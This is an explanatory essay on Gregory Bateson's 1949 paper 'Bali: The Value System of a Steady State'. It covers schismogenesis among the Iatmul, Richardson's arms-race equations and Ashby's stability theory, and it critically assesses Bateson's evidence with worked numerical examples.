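# Gregory Bateson's "Bali: The Value System of a Steady State" (1949)

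## What question did Bateson bring to Bali?

"Bali: The Value System of a Steady State", an essay by the British anthropologist Gregory Bateson, first appeared in 1949 in *Social Structure*, a volume that Meyer Fortes edited in honour of A. R. Radcliffe-Brown. It was reprinted in Bateson's collection *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972). Bateson argued that Balinese society lacks the escalating exchanges he had found among the Iatmul, a people of the Sepik River in New Guinea. He also argued that neither the Balinese nor their villages try to maximize any simple quantity such as wealth or prestige, and that the society still keeps moving, in what he called a steady state.

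The observations come from fieldwork with the American anthropologist Margaret Mead, whom Bateson married in Singapore in 1936 on the way to Bali, then part of the Netherlands East Indies. They settled in the highland village of Bajoeng Gede (now spelled Bayung Gede) and travelled elsewhere on the island for special studies, mostly of the arts. The usual dates, 1936–39, cover two stays. In 1938 the couple were back in New Guinea, where they shot about 11,500 feet of film of the Iatmul, according to the Institute for Intercultural Studies' page on film preservation. Suryanegara, writing about the music of their film *Trance and Dance in Bali*, says the film was shot on separate visits in 1937 and 1939.

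Photography became the main record partly by accident. On 20 September 1936, Bateson took about 60 photographs and 200 feet of film of one village family while Mead and their Balinese secretary, I Madé Kalér, took notes. The result pleased them so much that they changed their method, according to the Library of Congress's exhibition *Margaret Mead*. They had planned on 2,000 photographs but came home with about 25,000, along with some 22,000 feet of film (the Institute's figure is 22,600), which at 16 mm runs for ten hours or more. Mead put clock times in her notes so that she could match the notes to the pictures later.

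Bateson and Mead printed 759 of the photographs in *Balinese Character* (1942). The 1949 essay has no photographs and cites the plates in the earlier book for much of its evidence.

### Boasting and display among the Iatmul

Bateson already had a theory when he came to Bali. He had worked among the Iatmul between 1929 and 1932, according to Monteiro and Brusco's *Naven (obra)* (2016), and he left for Bali immediately after finishing the manuscript of *Naven* (1936), his book about them. The book is named after a ceremony in which relatives celebrate a person's first achievements, with men dressing as women and women as men.

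The book's main tool was ethos, Bateson's term for the culturally standardized organization of a people's emotions and motives. He identified the Iatmul ethos by ordering his material until the same emphases recurred in different parts of Iatmul life. In 1949 he wrote that he could say for certain only that the notion had helped him think about data he had collected himself.

The Iatmul had no chiefs. Instead, groups of equal standing controlled one another. Bateson told of a man who defiled the ceremonial house of a junior age grade, one of the ranks through which Iatmul men passed by initiation. The other members were very angry but could do nothing, because the culprit belonged to their own grade. If he had defiled the big senior house, which several grades shared, his own grade would have defended him and the others would have started a brawl. The odd-numbered grades formed one camp and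 the even-numbered grades another, and each camp kept the other in order by quarrelling with it.

When one group of Iatmul men boasts, the other group has to match or beat the boast, and the first then has to do better still. This is an example of cumulative interaction, in which each party's act provokes a stronger act from the other. When cumulative interaction drives people or groups progressively apart in behaviour, Bateson called it schismogenesis, from the Greek for the birth of a split. The boasting match is symmetrical schismogenesis because both sides do the same kind of thing.

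Iatmul men and women provoked each other in a different way. The men put on displays and the women watched and admired them. Admiration encouraged more display, which called for more admiration. This is complementary schismogenesis, in which the two sides do different but matching things. The standard example is dominance and submission, and Bateson added care and helplessness.

Bateson had first published the idea in 1935, in an article that began by criticizing a committee's plan for studying contact between peoples. He proposed starting with groups that already live side by side in one society, such as the sexes, the old and the young, or aristocrats and commoners, because the same forces are easier to study when they are working quietly. He thought that either type of schismogenesis, if left alone, would end in hostility and the breakdown of the relationship, so he offered several guesses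 about what restrained it. One was a common enemy. Another was dependence, as when one group always sells sago and the other always sells fish. A little of the opposite type might also help. For example, a yearly game of village cricket between a squire and the villagers who otherwise defer to him could ease their relationship disproportionately.

Bateson also described a reciprocal pattern, in which the parties take turns. Sometimes group A sells sago to group B and sometimes B sells it to A, so individual exchanges are uneven but balance out over time. This pattern does not tend to escalate. He doubted, though, that it could restrain an escalation that had started for other reasons, since rival nations trade less with each other as their rivalry grows. He was writing about a Europe whose nations he described as "ready to fly at each other's throats."

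The types are appealing largely because they are easy to recognize. The claim that they escalate unless something stops them is much harder to support from the Iatmul material. Bateson had no careful record of any case from beginning to end, and he presented the stages of the process as his opinion.

### Vicious circles and thermostats

Bateson later said that *Naven* had brought him to the edge of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, but that he had lacked the concept of negative feedback. He learned of it in 1942, after his fieldwork had ended, at a conference where Warren McCulloch and Julian Bigelow, two early cyberneticians, were talking excitedly about feedback. The 1949 essay therefore puts both his Iatmul theory and his Balinese notes into a vocabulary he did not have during the fieldwork.

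Bateson defined regenerative and self-corrective circuits in a footnote. In a regenerative circuit, an increase in A causes an increase in B, which causes an increase in C, and so on until an increase in N causes an increase in A. If the circuit has a source of energy and nothing outside interferes, it runs faster and faster. This is a vicious circle, or positive feedback. A self-corrective circuit, which Bateson also called degenerative, contains at least one link where an increase in one thing causes a decrease in the next. House thermostats and steam engine governors work this way. Bateson added that the same physical circuit can be regenerative or self-corrective depending on its load and timing.

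The phrase "at least one" in Bateson's footnote is imprecise, because two reversals cancel. In dominance and submission, for example, more assertion from A brings less from B, and less from B brings more from A. Both links reverse the change, yet the loop is still a vicious circle. A loop corrects itself when the number of reversing links is odd. Taken literally, the footnote would class Bateson's own complementary schismogenesis with the thermostat, which is clearly not what he meant.

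### Richardson's arms race

Bateson turned to Lewis Fry Richardson for something more exact than circles. Richardson, a Quaker physicist, had begun writing equations for the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War, and he published a set of them in 1939. Bateson took from them the idea that in a rivalry the strength of A's action is proportional to the amount by which B is ahead, or (B − A). In an arms race, for example, a nation spends more the further it lags behind its rival. Bateson suggested that boasting might follow a similar rule, if anyone found a way to measure it.

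Bateson also wanted an equation for complementary relations, in which one party's action prompts the opposite action in the other. Richardson had equations for submission, but they described a submissiveness that slows warlike effort and finally reverses it. Bateson got the form he wanted by reversing the subtraction, so that A acts in proportion to (A − B), the amount by which A is already ahead, and B acts in proportion to (B − A). The party that is ahead then pushes further ahead while the other gives way.

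The table uses invented numbers, not Bateson's or Richardson's, to show what these rules do. Its last row adds a rule that Bateson did not state.

| What each side does at each step | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary: changes by half of its own lead | 11 and 10 | 11.5 and 9.5 | 12.5 and 8.5 |
| Rivalry, as Bateson put it: changes by half of the other's lead | 11 and 10 | 10.5 and 10.5 | 10.5 and 10.5 |
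| Response with restraint: adds the other's level, loses half its own | 10 and 10 | 15 and 15 | 22.5 and 22.5 |

The complementary rule behaves as Bateson wanted. The gap between the two parties doubles at every step, from 1 to 2 to 4, as they move in opposite directions. Parties who start exactly level stay level, but even the smallest initial difference determines which one becomes dominant.

Bateson's rule for rivalry does not produce escalation. The leader falls back, the laggard catches up, and then neither has a reason to move. It might be fairer to assume that only the party behind acts, since he mentions efforts to arm only when (B − A) is positive. In that case, a side at 10 that closes half the gap to a rival at 11 at each step climbs to 10.5, then 10.75, and the race ends as it nears 11. If each side instead wants to be 2 ahead and makes up half of the shortfall at each step, two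 sides at 10 go to 11, then 12, then 13. This race continues, but at a constant pace, whereas a vicious circle speeds up.

Richardson's basic equations have a different form. With x and y for the armaments of the two nations, they are:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each nation responds to the other's arms, α and β measure the fatigue and expense of keeping up its own, and g and h stand for grievances. Each side reacts to the other's total arms, whoever is ahead. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* show that the system settles down if αβ is greater than kl and has no stable resting point if kl is greater than αβ. So a runaway can happen only if the responses outweigh the restraints. In the last row of the table, k and l are 1 and α and β are a half, so kl is four times αβ and both sides' arms grow by half at every step.

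Richardson also wrote down the version with the difference in it and, like Bateson, called it rivalry. He called the basic version, which can escalate without limit, fear. His rivalry equations also include the ordinary restraints, and with them the system is stable whatever the numbers. Because real nations do get into arms races, Richardson concluded, in a book published in 1960, after his death, that rivalry of this sort plays some part in how nations behave towards each other but cannot account for it.

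Bateson seems to have reported the rivalry term correctly but picked the wrong equation for his purpose. He drew one real inference from the algebra. Since (B − A) is the negative of (A − B), some symmetrical behaviour should relieve an excessively complementary relationship, which would explain the squire's cricket. The inference works because the rivalry term closes the gap between the two sides, but for the same reason the term cannot drive an arms race. Bateson could have kept his argument by using Richardson's basic equations instead, which allow both escalation and a closing gap, at least where the two sides respond alike. If the last rule of the table starts at 11 and 10, the totals run 21, 31.5, 47.25, while the gap shrinks from 1 to a half to a quarter. The parties become more equal and more extreme together, as they do in a boasting match.

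The correction affects what one can infer about a peaceful society. If escalation depends on response outweighing restraint, a society could lack it for at least two reasons. Its people may hardly respond to provocation, or they may respond as strongly as anyone else but under heavier restraints. The absence of escalation alone does not show which is true.

A similar difficulty arises where escalation does occur. Richardson tested his basic equations on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, whose combined total rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913, and found a very good fit. But Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that pressures inside each country can also produce this kind of growth, even if the countries aren't reacting to each other. Armaments can at least be measured in money, while nobody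 has a unit for boasting or admiration. For the Iatmul, then, the equations can help us think clearly about a process but can't show that it took place.

### Escalation that ends in a climax

Bateson had another reason to doubt that the curve of escalation simply rises. In Richardson's scheme, something like fatigue restrains escalation. Bateson noticed that the bodily themes psychoanalysts associate with the erogenous zones, such as intruding and taking in, all describe complementary relationships. That suggested a sexual model for the curve, in which intensity builds to a certain point, something comparable to orgasm follows, and the tension drops.

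Bateson proposed that a conscious or unconscious wish for this release draws people on through contests that it would be sensible to leave. He thought the wish was often powerful in war, even though very few participants in a modern war ever get the release. He had already compared falling in love to schismogenesis with the signs reversed. He now treated the build-up to a fight and the build-up to love as often psychologically equivalent, citing the way people confuse fighting with lovemaking and use orgasm as a symbol of death.

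The claim that the pull of a climax keeps escalation going is the most speculative step in the theory. Bateson supported it with what "we know about human beings" in simple contests and with symbols of that kind, but gave no case in which anyone had tracked the tension as it rose and fell. If the claim is right, a people might avoid escalation by never learning to want the climax, and a fieldworker should look for this in childhood.

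Bateson had planned to apply the concept of ethos to the Balinese as soon as he arrived, but he never really did. He and Mead were busy with their cameras and with the psychology of child development, and he felt, at what he called "some inarticulate level", that the concept did not suit Bali. Ten years after the fieldwork, he thought he knew why. In his theory he had assumed that human beings tend towards cumulative, or schismogenic, interaction, but he had found no schismogenic sequences in Bali. He had to explain what happened to that tendency there, and what motivated the Balinese to put so much work into their ceremonies and art if rivalry and the hope of release did not.

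## What did Bateson think kept Balinese life from escalating?

Bateson first asked why Balinese life did not escalate, which he called a negative question, and then what motivated the Balinese. He discussed both mostly in short general statements, with few individual cases.

### Mothers and children

Bateson built his explanation on what he saw as the most important escalation in Bali, which occurred between parents and small children. In the typical sequence he described, a mother starts a small flirtation with her child, for example by pulling its penis. The child gets excited and the exchange builds for a few moments, but her attention wanders just as the child flings its arms around her neck. The child then works up to a temper tantrum. The mother watches with enjoyment or, if the child attacks her, brushes it off without showing anger.

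Bateson had already described this sequence in *The Frustration-Aggression Hypothesis and Culture* (1941), where he commented on the theory that people become aggressive when something blocks them from reaching a goal. He suggested that a child enjoys a small climax of love with its mother when she gives it an ice cream, and has a climax of hate when it throws a tantrum. The Balinese child gets neither, because by the time it hugs its mother or bursts into tears, she is lost in thought or talking to someone else. Bateson and Mead drew the same contrast in the text to plate 47 of *Balinese Character*. They add there that the mother never lets the flirtation end in an affectionate climax, as quoted in *Global Methodologies*, an essay that discusses their photography.

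Bateson drew different inferences in the two papers about what the child learns from this. In 1949 he suggested that the child acquires a deep distrust of this kind of involvement. In 1941 he thought the child learns to take pleasure where its mother does, in preliminary steps that lead to no definite goal. Presumably, a child who learned distrust would grow up to hold back from other people, while one who learned to enjoy the preliminaries would join in readily and not mind if nothing came of it. The earlier version fits better with the busy adults of the 1941 paper, whom Bateson described as "infinitely willing to suffer interruption". He and Mead never saw a Balinese person annoyed at being interrupted.

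A mother might also tease her child by suckling another woman's baby and enjoying her own child's efforts to push the other baby away. Bateson thought such scenes make the child less competitive, which isn't obvious, since the mother is deliberately provoking jealousy. His argument works only if the rivalry comes to nothing, as the flirtation does.

Bateson wrote that "we know how it is that the Balinese are nonschismogenic", but he conceded in a footnote that the data were too imprecise to give any clue to how the learning worked, and he left that to laboratory experiments. The photographs can show that some mothers behaved in this way, but not that it made their children calm as adults, because he and Mead left Bali before any of the babies had grown up.

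### Quarrels, war and rank

Adults had formal ways of dealing with a quarrel. Two men who had quarrelled would go to the office of the rajah's local representative and register the quarrel. They agreed that if either spoke to the other, he would pay a fine or make an offering to the gods. If the quarrel ended, they could formally cancel the agreement. Even small children practised smaller avoidances of this kind, called *pwik*.

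Bateson noticed that the procedure was a way of recognizing the men's hostility, not of making them friends. He thought it possibly fixed their relationship in that state. Silence would certainly stop an exchange of insults from growing, but in the essay he didn't follow any pair of silent men to find out whether their anger held steady, faded or got worse.

Bateson gave similar evidence about war. An old rampart and ditch surrounded the village of Bajoeng Gede, and the villagers explained them by describing a quarrel between two neighbours. One would dig a ditch around his house, and when the other came to fight, he would find the ditch and there would be no fight. Bateson compared this to a Maginot Line on both sides, referring to the fortifications France built along its border with Germany. He also wrote that the land between neighbouring kingdoms was mostly deserted, apart from vagrants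 and exiles.

Bateson claimed only that people in 1936–39 thought of the old wars as involving much mutual avoidance. He saw no such war himself, and somebody must once have feared an attack enough to dig the ditch. He also mentioned an exception, the Balinese kingdom of Karangasem, which set out to conquer the neighbouring island of Lombok in the early eighteenth century. He assumed that a very different psychology of warfare had developed there, which nobody had studied.

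Balinese speech also seemed to him to avoid build-up. Oratory was almost absent, and when someone tried to hold a person's attention or stir a group, the listeners' minds soon wandered, much as the mother's does. A storyteller would stop after a sentence or two, wait for someone to ask a concrete question about the plot, then answer it and go on. Bateson inferred that these interruptions broke the tension. They may have, but he called them "irrelevant", an odd description of questions about the plot. Such questions could also keep an audience interested.

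The Balinese system of rank left people little to compete for. Bateson described both the caste system and the village council, a hierarchy of all full citizens, as rigid. A man could lose his council membership for various offences, but if the others took him back, he returned to his old position relative to them. Members did move up, as one of Bateson's stories is about a poor man nearing the top, but apparently not by overtaking anyone. In "Morale and National Character", a wartime essay in the same collection, Bateson wrote that the mountain villages had no political factions and that men and women there behaved only slightly differently. Such villages would have few opposed sides between which escalation could start.

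If the mother's inattention works as Bateson believed, it weakens people's responses to provocation, whereas the fine for speaking, the ditch and the fixed ranks restrain strong responses. Bateson treated all of them as expressions of one distaste for escalation. But if childhood had made adults indifferent to provocation, they would have had little need to register their quarrels. The formal avoidances suggest that Balinese adults could still become angry enough for silence to be a sensible precaution.

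### The plateau

Bateson proposed that as children adjust to Balinese life, they may come to substitute a plateau, or sustained level of intensity, for a build-up to a climax. He said he could not clearly document this for sexual relations, but that there were indications of it in trance and in quarrels. His example for quarrels was the procedure for registering them, which he thought fit the pattern if he had interpreted it correctly. The essay does not describe the course of a trance, so readers cannot judge that case for themselves.

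As another example, Bateson wrote that Balinese music, drama and other arts generally lack a climax. The music progresses according to the logic of its formal structure, and its intensity varies with how far that structure has been worked out. He contrasted this with the rising intensity of modern Western music.

Bateson cited the composer Colin McPhee, who had lived in Bali for four years, on Balinese music. In *The "Absolute" Music of Bali*, McPhee (1935) called this music static in conception and described Western music as generally "the expression of a crisis, a conflict". He found Balinese music impersonal and thought its beauty came from form and pattern. These views agree with Bateson's, but McPhee also called the music "extremely dynamic" in performance and wrote of the "incredible excitement" that gongs and cymbals bring to a warrior dance. He did not say that the music lacks a climax,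 so that conclusion seems to be Bateson's own.

One passage in McPhee supports both sides. At a temple festival, four or more orchestras may play at once, each with its own instruments and style. He wrote that the occasion requires "a state of music" for a certain length of time, which is close to a plateau. But in the sentence before, he placed this clash of orchestras "at the climax of a ritual".

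Deleuze and Guattari (1980) later made the word "plateau" famous in *A Thousand Plateaus*, a work of French philosophy. They took the term from Bateson and called the parts of their book plateaus. When they quoted his sentence, they dropped its opening words, "It is possible that", and inserted "[sexual]" before "climax". These changes presented the sexual case, which Bateson could not document, as his example.

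### "Not found" or "rare"

At the start of his evidence, Bateson wrote that schismogenic sequences "were not found in Bali", but when he summarized his procedure at the end of the essay, he wrote that they "are rare in Bali". The second statement is the accurate one, because he promised exceptions immediately after making the first. His first exception was the mother and child. Shaw (2015), in *Bringing Deleuze and Guattari down to Earth through Gregory Bateson*, also takes him to mean that Balinese society is not wholly free of escalation. Bateson gave no count, so it is hard to tell how rare these sequences were.

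In a footnote to the 1941 paper, Bateson listed two other exceptions that he left out in 1949, both occasions when Balinese adults showed rage. At cockfights, people shouted at anyone who broke the rules or who lost a bet and then confessed to having no money. If villagers caught a thief in the act, especially a cattle thief, they usually mobbed and killed him.

Bateson thought that these cases amplified his thesis. He suggested that the Balinese became enraged when someone suddenly and openly threatened the intricate conventions they lived by. But he also noted that cockfights had clear climaxes of excitement, both between the birds and among the spectators, and an atmosphere quite unlike that of daily life. He wrote that men took to cockfighting compulsively in times of misfortune, and that people commonly described a boy and girl attracted to each other as staring like two cocks with their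 feathers up.

The cockfight shows that Balinese men knew how to build up to a climax and sought it out, which is a problem for the idea that their childhood had trained them out of wanting one. Bateson could reply that they had learned to avoid climax only in dealings between people, and that the fight between the birds let them enjoy it indirectly, but the footnote has no evidence that tests this. The cockfight does not prove that schismogenesis occurred, because a cheering crowd isn't necessarily two parties provoking each other.

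### What moved the Balinese

After explaining what the Balinese did not do, Bateson turned to what they did, and first ruled out need and greed as motives. The Balinese, especially in the plains, were neither hungry nor poverty-stricken, and they spent food and wealth lavishly on things that produced nothing. Some people counted as poor, but none were in danger of starving, and the Balinese were deeply shocked to hear that people might starve in big Western cities.

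The Balinese were careful with money in small dealings but occasionally spent large sums on a ceremony. Most people saved only until they had enough for the next one. The few who kept trying to increase their wealth seemed odd to their neighbours and were not much liked. Bateson compared this pattern to a relaxation oscillation, in which something builds up slowly to a threshold, discharges quickly and starts to build up again. Savings that follow this pattern rise and fall but have no long-term tendency to grow. Bateson added that the Balinese themselves saw it as the natural course of their transactions.

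Family savings build up slowly and are spent suddenly, a pattern of rise and release that Bateson said was missing from Balinese quarrels and music. But the savings grow because each family keeps putting pennies aside, and as long as families aren't trying to outdo one another, one family's saving doesn't provoke others to save more. The example therefore fits the claim that cumulative interaction was absent, but it counts against any broader claim that Balinese life had no climaxes.

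Apart from this saving, Bateson thought, the Balinese commonly valued an activity for itself and not for a later result. Artists, dancers and priests might receive money, but it rarely covered even their time and materials. A theatre troupe might save its earnings for new costumes, but its members usually still had to contribute a good deal of their own money to buy them. People took elaborate structures of flowers and fruit to temple feasts, although the god would neither reward them for the gift nor punish them for staying away. Bateson inferred that they found satisfaction in doing beautifully, along with everybody else, what was correct for the occasion.

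In the 1941 paper, Bateson described people who either enjoyed being busy or let their muscles carry on automatically while they sang songs from the last opera performed in the village. *Balinese Character* includes photographs of how they learned such skills. In one series, a dancing teacher moves the pupil's body into the correct positions. According to the Library of Congress, Bateson and Mead argued that this taught passivity and "a separate awareness in different parts of the body". The photographs show the teaching method, but Bateson and Mead inferred the awareness.

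### Knowing one's place

The Balinese also depended heavily on knowing where they were. Bateson reported that a dancer driven over twisting roads might be unable to dance until he saw a landmark, such as the central mountain from which the Balinese take their directions. Social position mattered in the same way. Two strangers could not talk freely until each knew the other's caste, because caste determined which forms of language they should use. One would ask, "Where do you sit?", to learn whether the other's caste was high or low.

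People often explained their actions by referring to the village, which they personified as *I Desa*, or "Mr. Village", and worshipped as a god. One rule for the village's money was that "the village does not lose". If it sold an animal from its herd, for example, it could not accept less than it had paid. Bateson stressed that this rule sets a minimum and doesn't tell anyone to make the treasury as large as possible. That is a fair reading of the rule, but a village could follow it and still bargain for the highest price. Only a record of actual sales would show whether villages wanted more than to break even.

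Bateson and Mead asked what would happen if a poor man nearing the top of the council refused to pay for the expensive ceremony required of him. People first answered that *I Desa* would lend him the money. When pressed, they said that nobody had ever refused, but that if somebody did, nobody would go through the ceremony again. Bateson concluded that the Balinese valued the continuation of the process for its own sake. People who expect one refusal to end the custom also have a practical reason to lend the money.

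The Balinese called permissible conduct *dadi*. They ranked correct conduct, which they found beautiful, above it, and conduct that was not *dadi* below it. Bateson warned against translating the word as "legal" or "polite", because both depend on somebody's judgement, whereas *dadi* meant that an act was regular in the circumstances. A person without caste who addressed a prince in ordinary language might annoy him, but nobody thought the prince had made the rule, and the offence was against the order of the universe. Even a man who committed incest, for which the community might expel him, was seen as "an unfortunate person" guilty only of stupidity and clumsiness.

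This mildness is hard to reconcile with the killing of thieves. Bateson suggested that the Balinese became enraged when someone openly threatened their conventions. That would explain the killings, but incest breaks a convention too. He may have meant that the suddenness of catching a thief in the act made the difference.

The rules were also extremely complicated, and nobody could deduce them from respect for superiors or consideration for other people's feelings. Bateson therefore described the individual Balinese as continually anxious about making a misstep, "like a tightrope walker". Mead had a related impression from her medical work. According to the Library of Congress, babies she had treated screamed in terror when they saw her, and she attributed this to a general tone of fear that they picked up from their mothers. But babies in many places scream at strangers who have given them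 medicine, so this is weak evidence about the Balinese in particular.

### Balance

Bateson meant the tightrope walker as more than a figure of speech. He pointed to the fear of losing support in Balinese childhood, and to the way people lift children up as they would a superior or a god. The Witch, a figure who stands for fear, makes a gesture that the Balinese describe as that of a man falling from a coconut palm when he suddenly sees a snake. Their ordinary phrase for the time before Europeans came was "when the world was steady". Bateson also found a preoccupation with balance in a large proportion of the 1,200 carvings he and Mead had collected, but admitted that this judgement was subjective and Western and that he couldn't yet quantify it.

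His best example is a photograph from *Balinese Character* of a little girl in trance standing on a man's shoulders. She can steer him wherever she likes by leaning, because he then has to move in the same direction to keep her from falling.

This arrangement matches what Bateson had written about rank in "Morale and National Character". In Bali the gods were the people's children, whereas Europeans tend to picture a god or king as the father of his people. A Balinese god who spoke through someone in trance addressed the listeners as "father", and the people spoiled their rajah like a child. Those of high status were looked after and put on a display, while those of low status looked after them and watched. The girl on the man's shoulders has the high-status role in every respect.

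The girl's lean and her bearer's step also form a self-corrective circuit. The further she leans, the further he steps, and the step brings his feet back under her weight. As long as she keeps leaning, he has to keep walking, so they can travel a long way without losing their balance. If he stood still, she would fall. Bateson thought that the Balinese had generalized the idea that balance requires motion from the body to their relations with one another, and that this partly explained why people who weren't trying to get ahead were always so busy. The photograph shows how the physical balance works, but he based the extension to social life on the resemblance between this case and the others he had collected.

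## How can a society hold steady without maximizing anything?

After describing Balinese motives, Bateson tried to state in general terms how such a society differs from a competitive one. He noted that most sociologists assume people try to maximize something. He admitted that he had tacitly assumed this too in his theory of schismogenesis, with prestige, self-esteem or even submissiveness in place of the economist's value. The Balinese did not seem to maximize anything so simple, so he took a theory about purely competitive people and changed its assumptions one at a time until the people in it resembled the Balinese.

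### Players who want only one thing

Bateson drew on game theory, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out in a 1944 book. The players in their theory want only one thing, which can be measured on a single scale such as money, and they are intelligent enough to solve any problem the game presents. Under some rules, they benefit from forming coalitions. Bateson treated social organizations as analogous to these coalitions.

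Bateson then listed ways people differ from the players. People have to learn, and the rules they learn become part of their character. Each play of the game ends after a finite number of moves, when everyone settles up and starts afresh, whereas in life there are more unknowns the further ahead one looks. The players can't go broke or get bored, so a loser can keep losing forever.

People, like other mammals, need many things that cannot replace one another. Calcium cannot make up for a lack of vitamins, nor an amino acid for a lack of oxygen. Mammals also do not try to get as much as possible of any of these things, because too much may be as harmful as too little. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave the example of blood glucose, which in people should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. If it falls below about 0.07, the adrenal glands release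 adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose. If it rises too far, the pancreas releases more insulin and the liver removes glucose from the blood.

Bateson simplified his model by keeping only two differences, the many needs and the possibility of ruin. Leaving out the open future weakens his argument. A limited need for calcium does not imply a limited wish for money, because money can buy calcium and most other things someone might turn out to lack. People have more reason to build up a reserve when they can foresee less.

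Bateson found it curious that mammals with varied needs could come to pursue money, prestige or power as if nothing else mattered. He suggested asking how Iatmul society imposed such narrow values on its members. Anthropologists usually looked for the answer in childhood. Bateson proposed that they could also ignore learning for the moment, as von Neumann did, and work out which strategies people's situations called for. He claimed that when people recognize they are competing, competition "inevitably" reduces a complex range of values to simple and even monotone ones, of which more is always better.

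Bateson cited an article by L. K. Frank, "The Cost of Competition" (1940), but gave no example. A weaker version of the claim is plausible. Rivals need a common measure to know who is winning, and anyone who attends to other things may fall behind someone who doesn't. But the pressure to focus on that measure depends on what happens to the loser. A shopkeeper who falls behind may lose the shop, while losing a boasting match doesn't threaten a man's livelihood, so that kind of competition leaves room for other values.

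### The umpire and the council

Bateson next imagined a group of identical players who could be ruined, and an umpire who wanted to keep the group stable. The umpire could change some of the rules or the odds of chance moves. He would be in more or less continual conflict with the players, since each would still be trying to win as much as possible.

An example with invented numbers, not Bateson's, shows how this could work. Two players with 5 tokens each bet one token at a time at even odds. On average, one of them goes broke after 25 bets. If an umpire makes sure that anyone down to 1 token wins the next bet, the players' holdings keep moving between 1 and 9 and nobody goes broke, even if both players want only tokens. In the long run, the umpire decides one bet in eight and leaves the rest to chance.

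The example also shows why people might accumulate wealth without being greedy. If each player starts with 10 tokens and there is no umpire, the game lasts 100 bets on average, four times as long as before. A cautious player has reason to want a larger reserve, but an umpire who prevents ruin removes that reason. Bateson and Mead heard that one village would lend to the poor for a council ceremony. If villages generally lent to the poor, the Balinese may have cared little about accumulating wealth partly because they were insured, regardless of what they had learned as children.

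In the next version of the model, a village council made up of all the players replaces the umpire. The players still compete in daily life, but in council they try to keep any simple quantity from growing so much that it does irreversible damage.

Bateson assumed that the players would behave this way in council but did not explain why. A player with 9 tokens has an obvious reason to vote against the umpire's rule. In a larger group, a majority could form a coalition and use its control of the rules to enrich itself, a possibility that von Neumann's theory covers. Bateson touched on this only in a footnote, where he suggested, without pursuing the idea, that dealings among the Balinese might form what von Neumann would call a "non-essential" game, in which players gain nothing by forming coalitions.

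Finally, Bateson gave the players reasons to maintain the steady state in daily life as well. He drew these from his report on Bali, which described childhood lessons against cumulative interaction, fixed ranks and a concern with balance. In the token game, the equivalent would be for any player who reaches 8 tokens to lose the next bet on purpose. Holdings would then move between 2 and 8, and the umpire would never have to act.

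This last change brings the model closest to Bali, but the game then explains little, because the players now want the result that the umpire used to impose. To explain why they want it, Bateson had to rely on his account of childhood and social organization. The earlier version with the umpire is more surprising, because the group stays steady even though its members are thoroughly competitive.

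### What has to stay free to move

Bateson took his general principle from "Effect of Controls on Stability", a short note that Ashby published in *Nature* in February 1945. He credited Ashby with showing that a complex system can continue only if no variable in it is maximized, because any continued increase leads to irreversible changes, which then limit the increase. According to Bateson, Ashby also showed that certain variables must be free to vary. For example, a steam engine's governor has weights that move apart as the engine speeds up, reducing the flow of steam. If someone clamps the weights, the engine is unlikely to hold its speed. Similarly, a tightrope walker has to keep changing the forces on the balancing pole.

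*Design for a Brain*, which lists the 1945 note among the references for its chapter on stability, contains a numerical example of the point about free variables. Written as equations for three linked quantities, it is:

dx/dt = 6x + 5y − 10z

dy/dt = −4x − 3y − z

dz/dt = 4x + 2y − 6z

The three quantities return to zero after a disturbance if all of them are free to change, but holding z constant makes the other two unstable. Suppose x is 5, y is −4, and z is held at zero. Then x grows at a rate of 10 and y falls at a rate of 8, and both move away from zero faster and faster. If z is free, it starts to rise at a rate of 12, and the term −10z soon pulls x back.

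In the token game, the odds correspond to z. If they stay even, someone eventually goes broke. The umpire keeps the holdings within limits by letting the odds change.

Bateson's other principle is harder to defend, and needs to be restricted to variables that put more strain on the rest of the system as they grow. It applies to a thermostat described in Ashby's book, which has one part fitted backwards and so heats without limit unless something else intervenes, such as its solder melting. That runaway ends in irreversible damage. But some quantities can increase forever without harming anything. The number of festivals a village has ever held, for instance, goes up every year.

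Ashby also showed that stability belongs to a whole system and not to its parts. In another of his examples, each of three variables is stable by itself, and so is every pair, but all three together are unstable. This poses a difficulty for the last step of Bateson's model, in which he gave each person a steadying motive. A society of people who all avoid escalation may well be steady, but confirming that would require studying how they affect one another.

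### Stability and the village fines

Bateson wrote that the Balinese individual and village seemed concerned to maximize something that "we may call stability", so he did not quite say that they maximized nothing. He warned, though, that he might be using "maximize" very metaphorically.

Anyone who wants to stay within limits can be described as maximizing something. The umpire in the token game, for example, could score one point for every bet after which both players still have tokens, and try to get as many points as possible. He would still prefer each player's holdings to be in the middle of the range rather than at either end. Describing his aim this way does not contradict Bateson, who needed to deny only that the Balinese maximize simple quantities such as wealth.

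The vagueness of "stability" is a more serious problem. Ashby insisted on specifying the variables and their range of values before asking whether a system is stable. A square card balanced on one edge, for example, is stable if pushed along the edge and unstable if pushed across it. Bateson did not list the variables and limits for a Balinese village, and without them almost any village that had survived could count as stable.

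Bateson did admit that the village appeared to maximize one simple quantity, the size of a fine. Most fines began very small, but the village raised them steeply if the offender delayed payment. If he showed any sign of refusing to pay, the village immediately demanded an enormous sum and took away his membership in the community until he gave up his opposition. It might then excuse part of the fine.

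Bateson probably conceded too much here. A village that wanted the largest possible fine would not start with a small one or give up part of it at the end. The fine behaves more like the governor's weights, changing a lot so that the members' willingness to obey can stay constant. The enormous fine was for "opposing the village", and the essay mentions no amount of opposition that the village would tolerate. If the village did maximize anything, it was more likely obedience than money.

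The fines also show how the council differs from Bateson's umpire, who exists to save players from ruin. The council could threaten a man with something close to ruin, the loss of group membership, which Bateson described as one of the most serious sanctions in Balinese culture. It apparently protected the village's way of life first, and individuals as long as they went along with it. The mounting fine also looks like escalation, since each refusal brings a heavier demand. It differs from a boasting match because the village is much stronger than the offender, who can end the exchange by giving in.

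### Two ways to hold steady

Bateson allowed that a society like that of the Iatmul could also be in a steady state if it restrained its regenerative circuits. He compared each person in such a circuit to a relay, because the energy for a reply to an insult comes from the insulted man's own metabolism, not from the insult. A slight provocation can therefore set off a large response.

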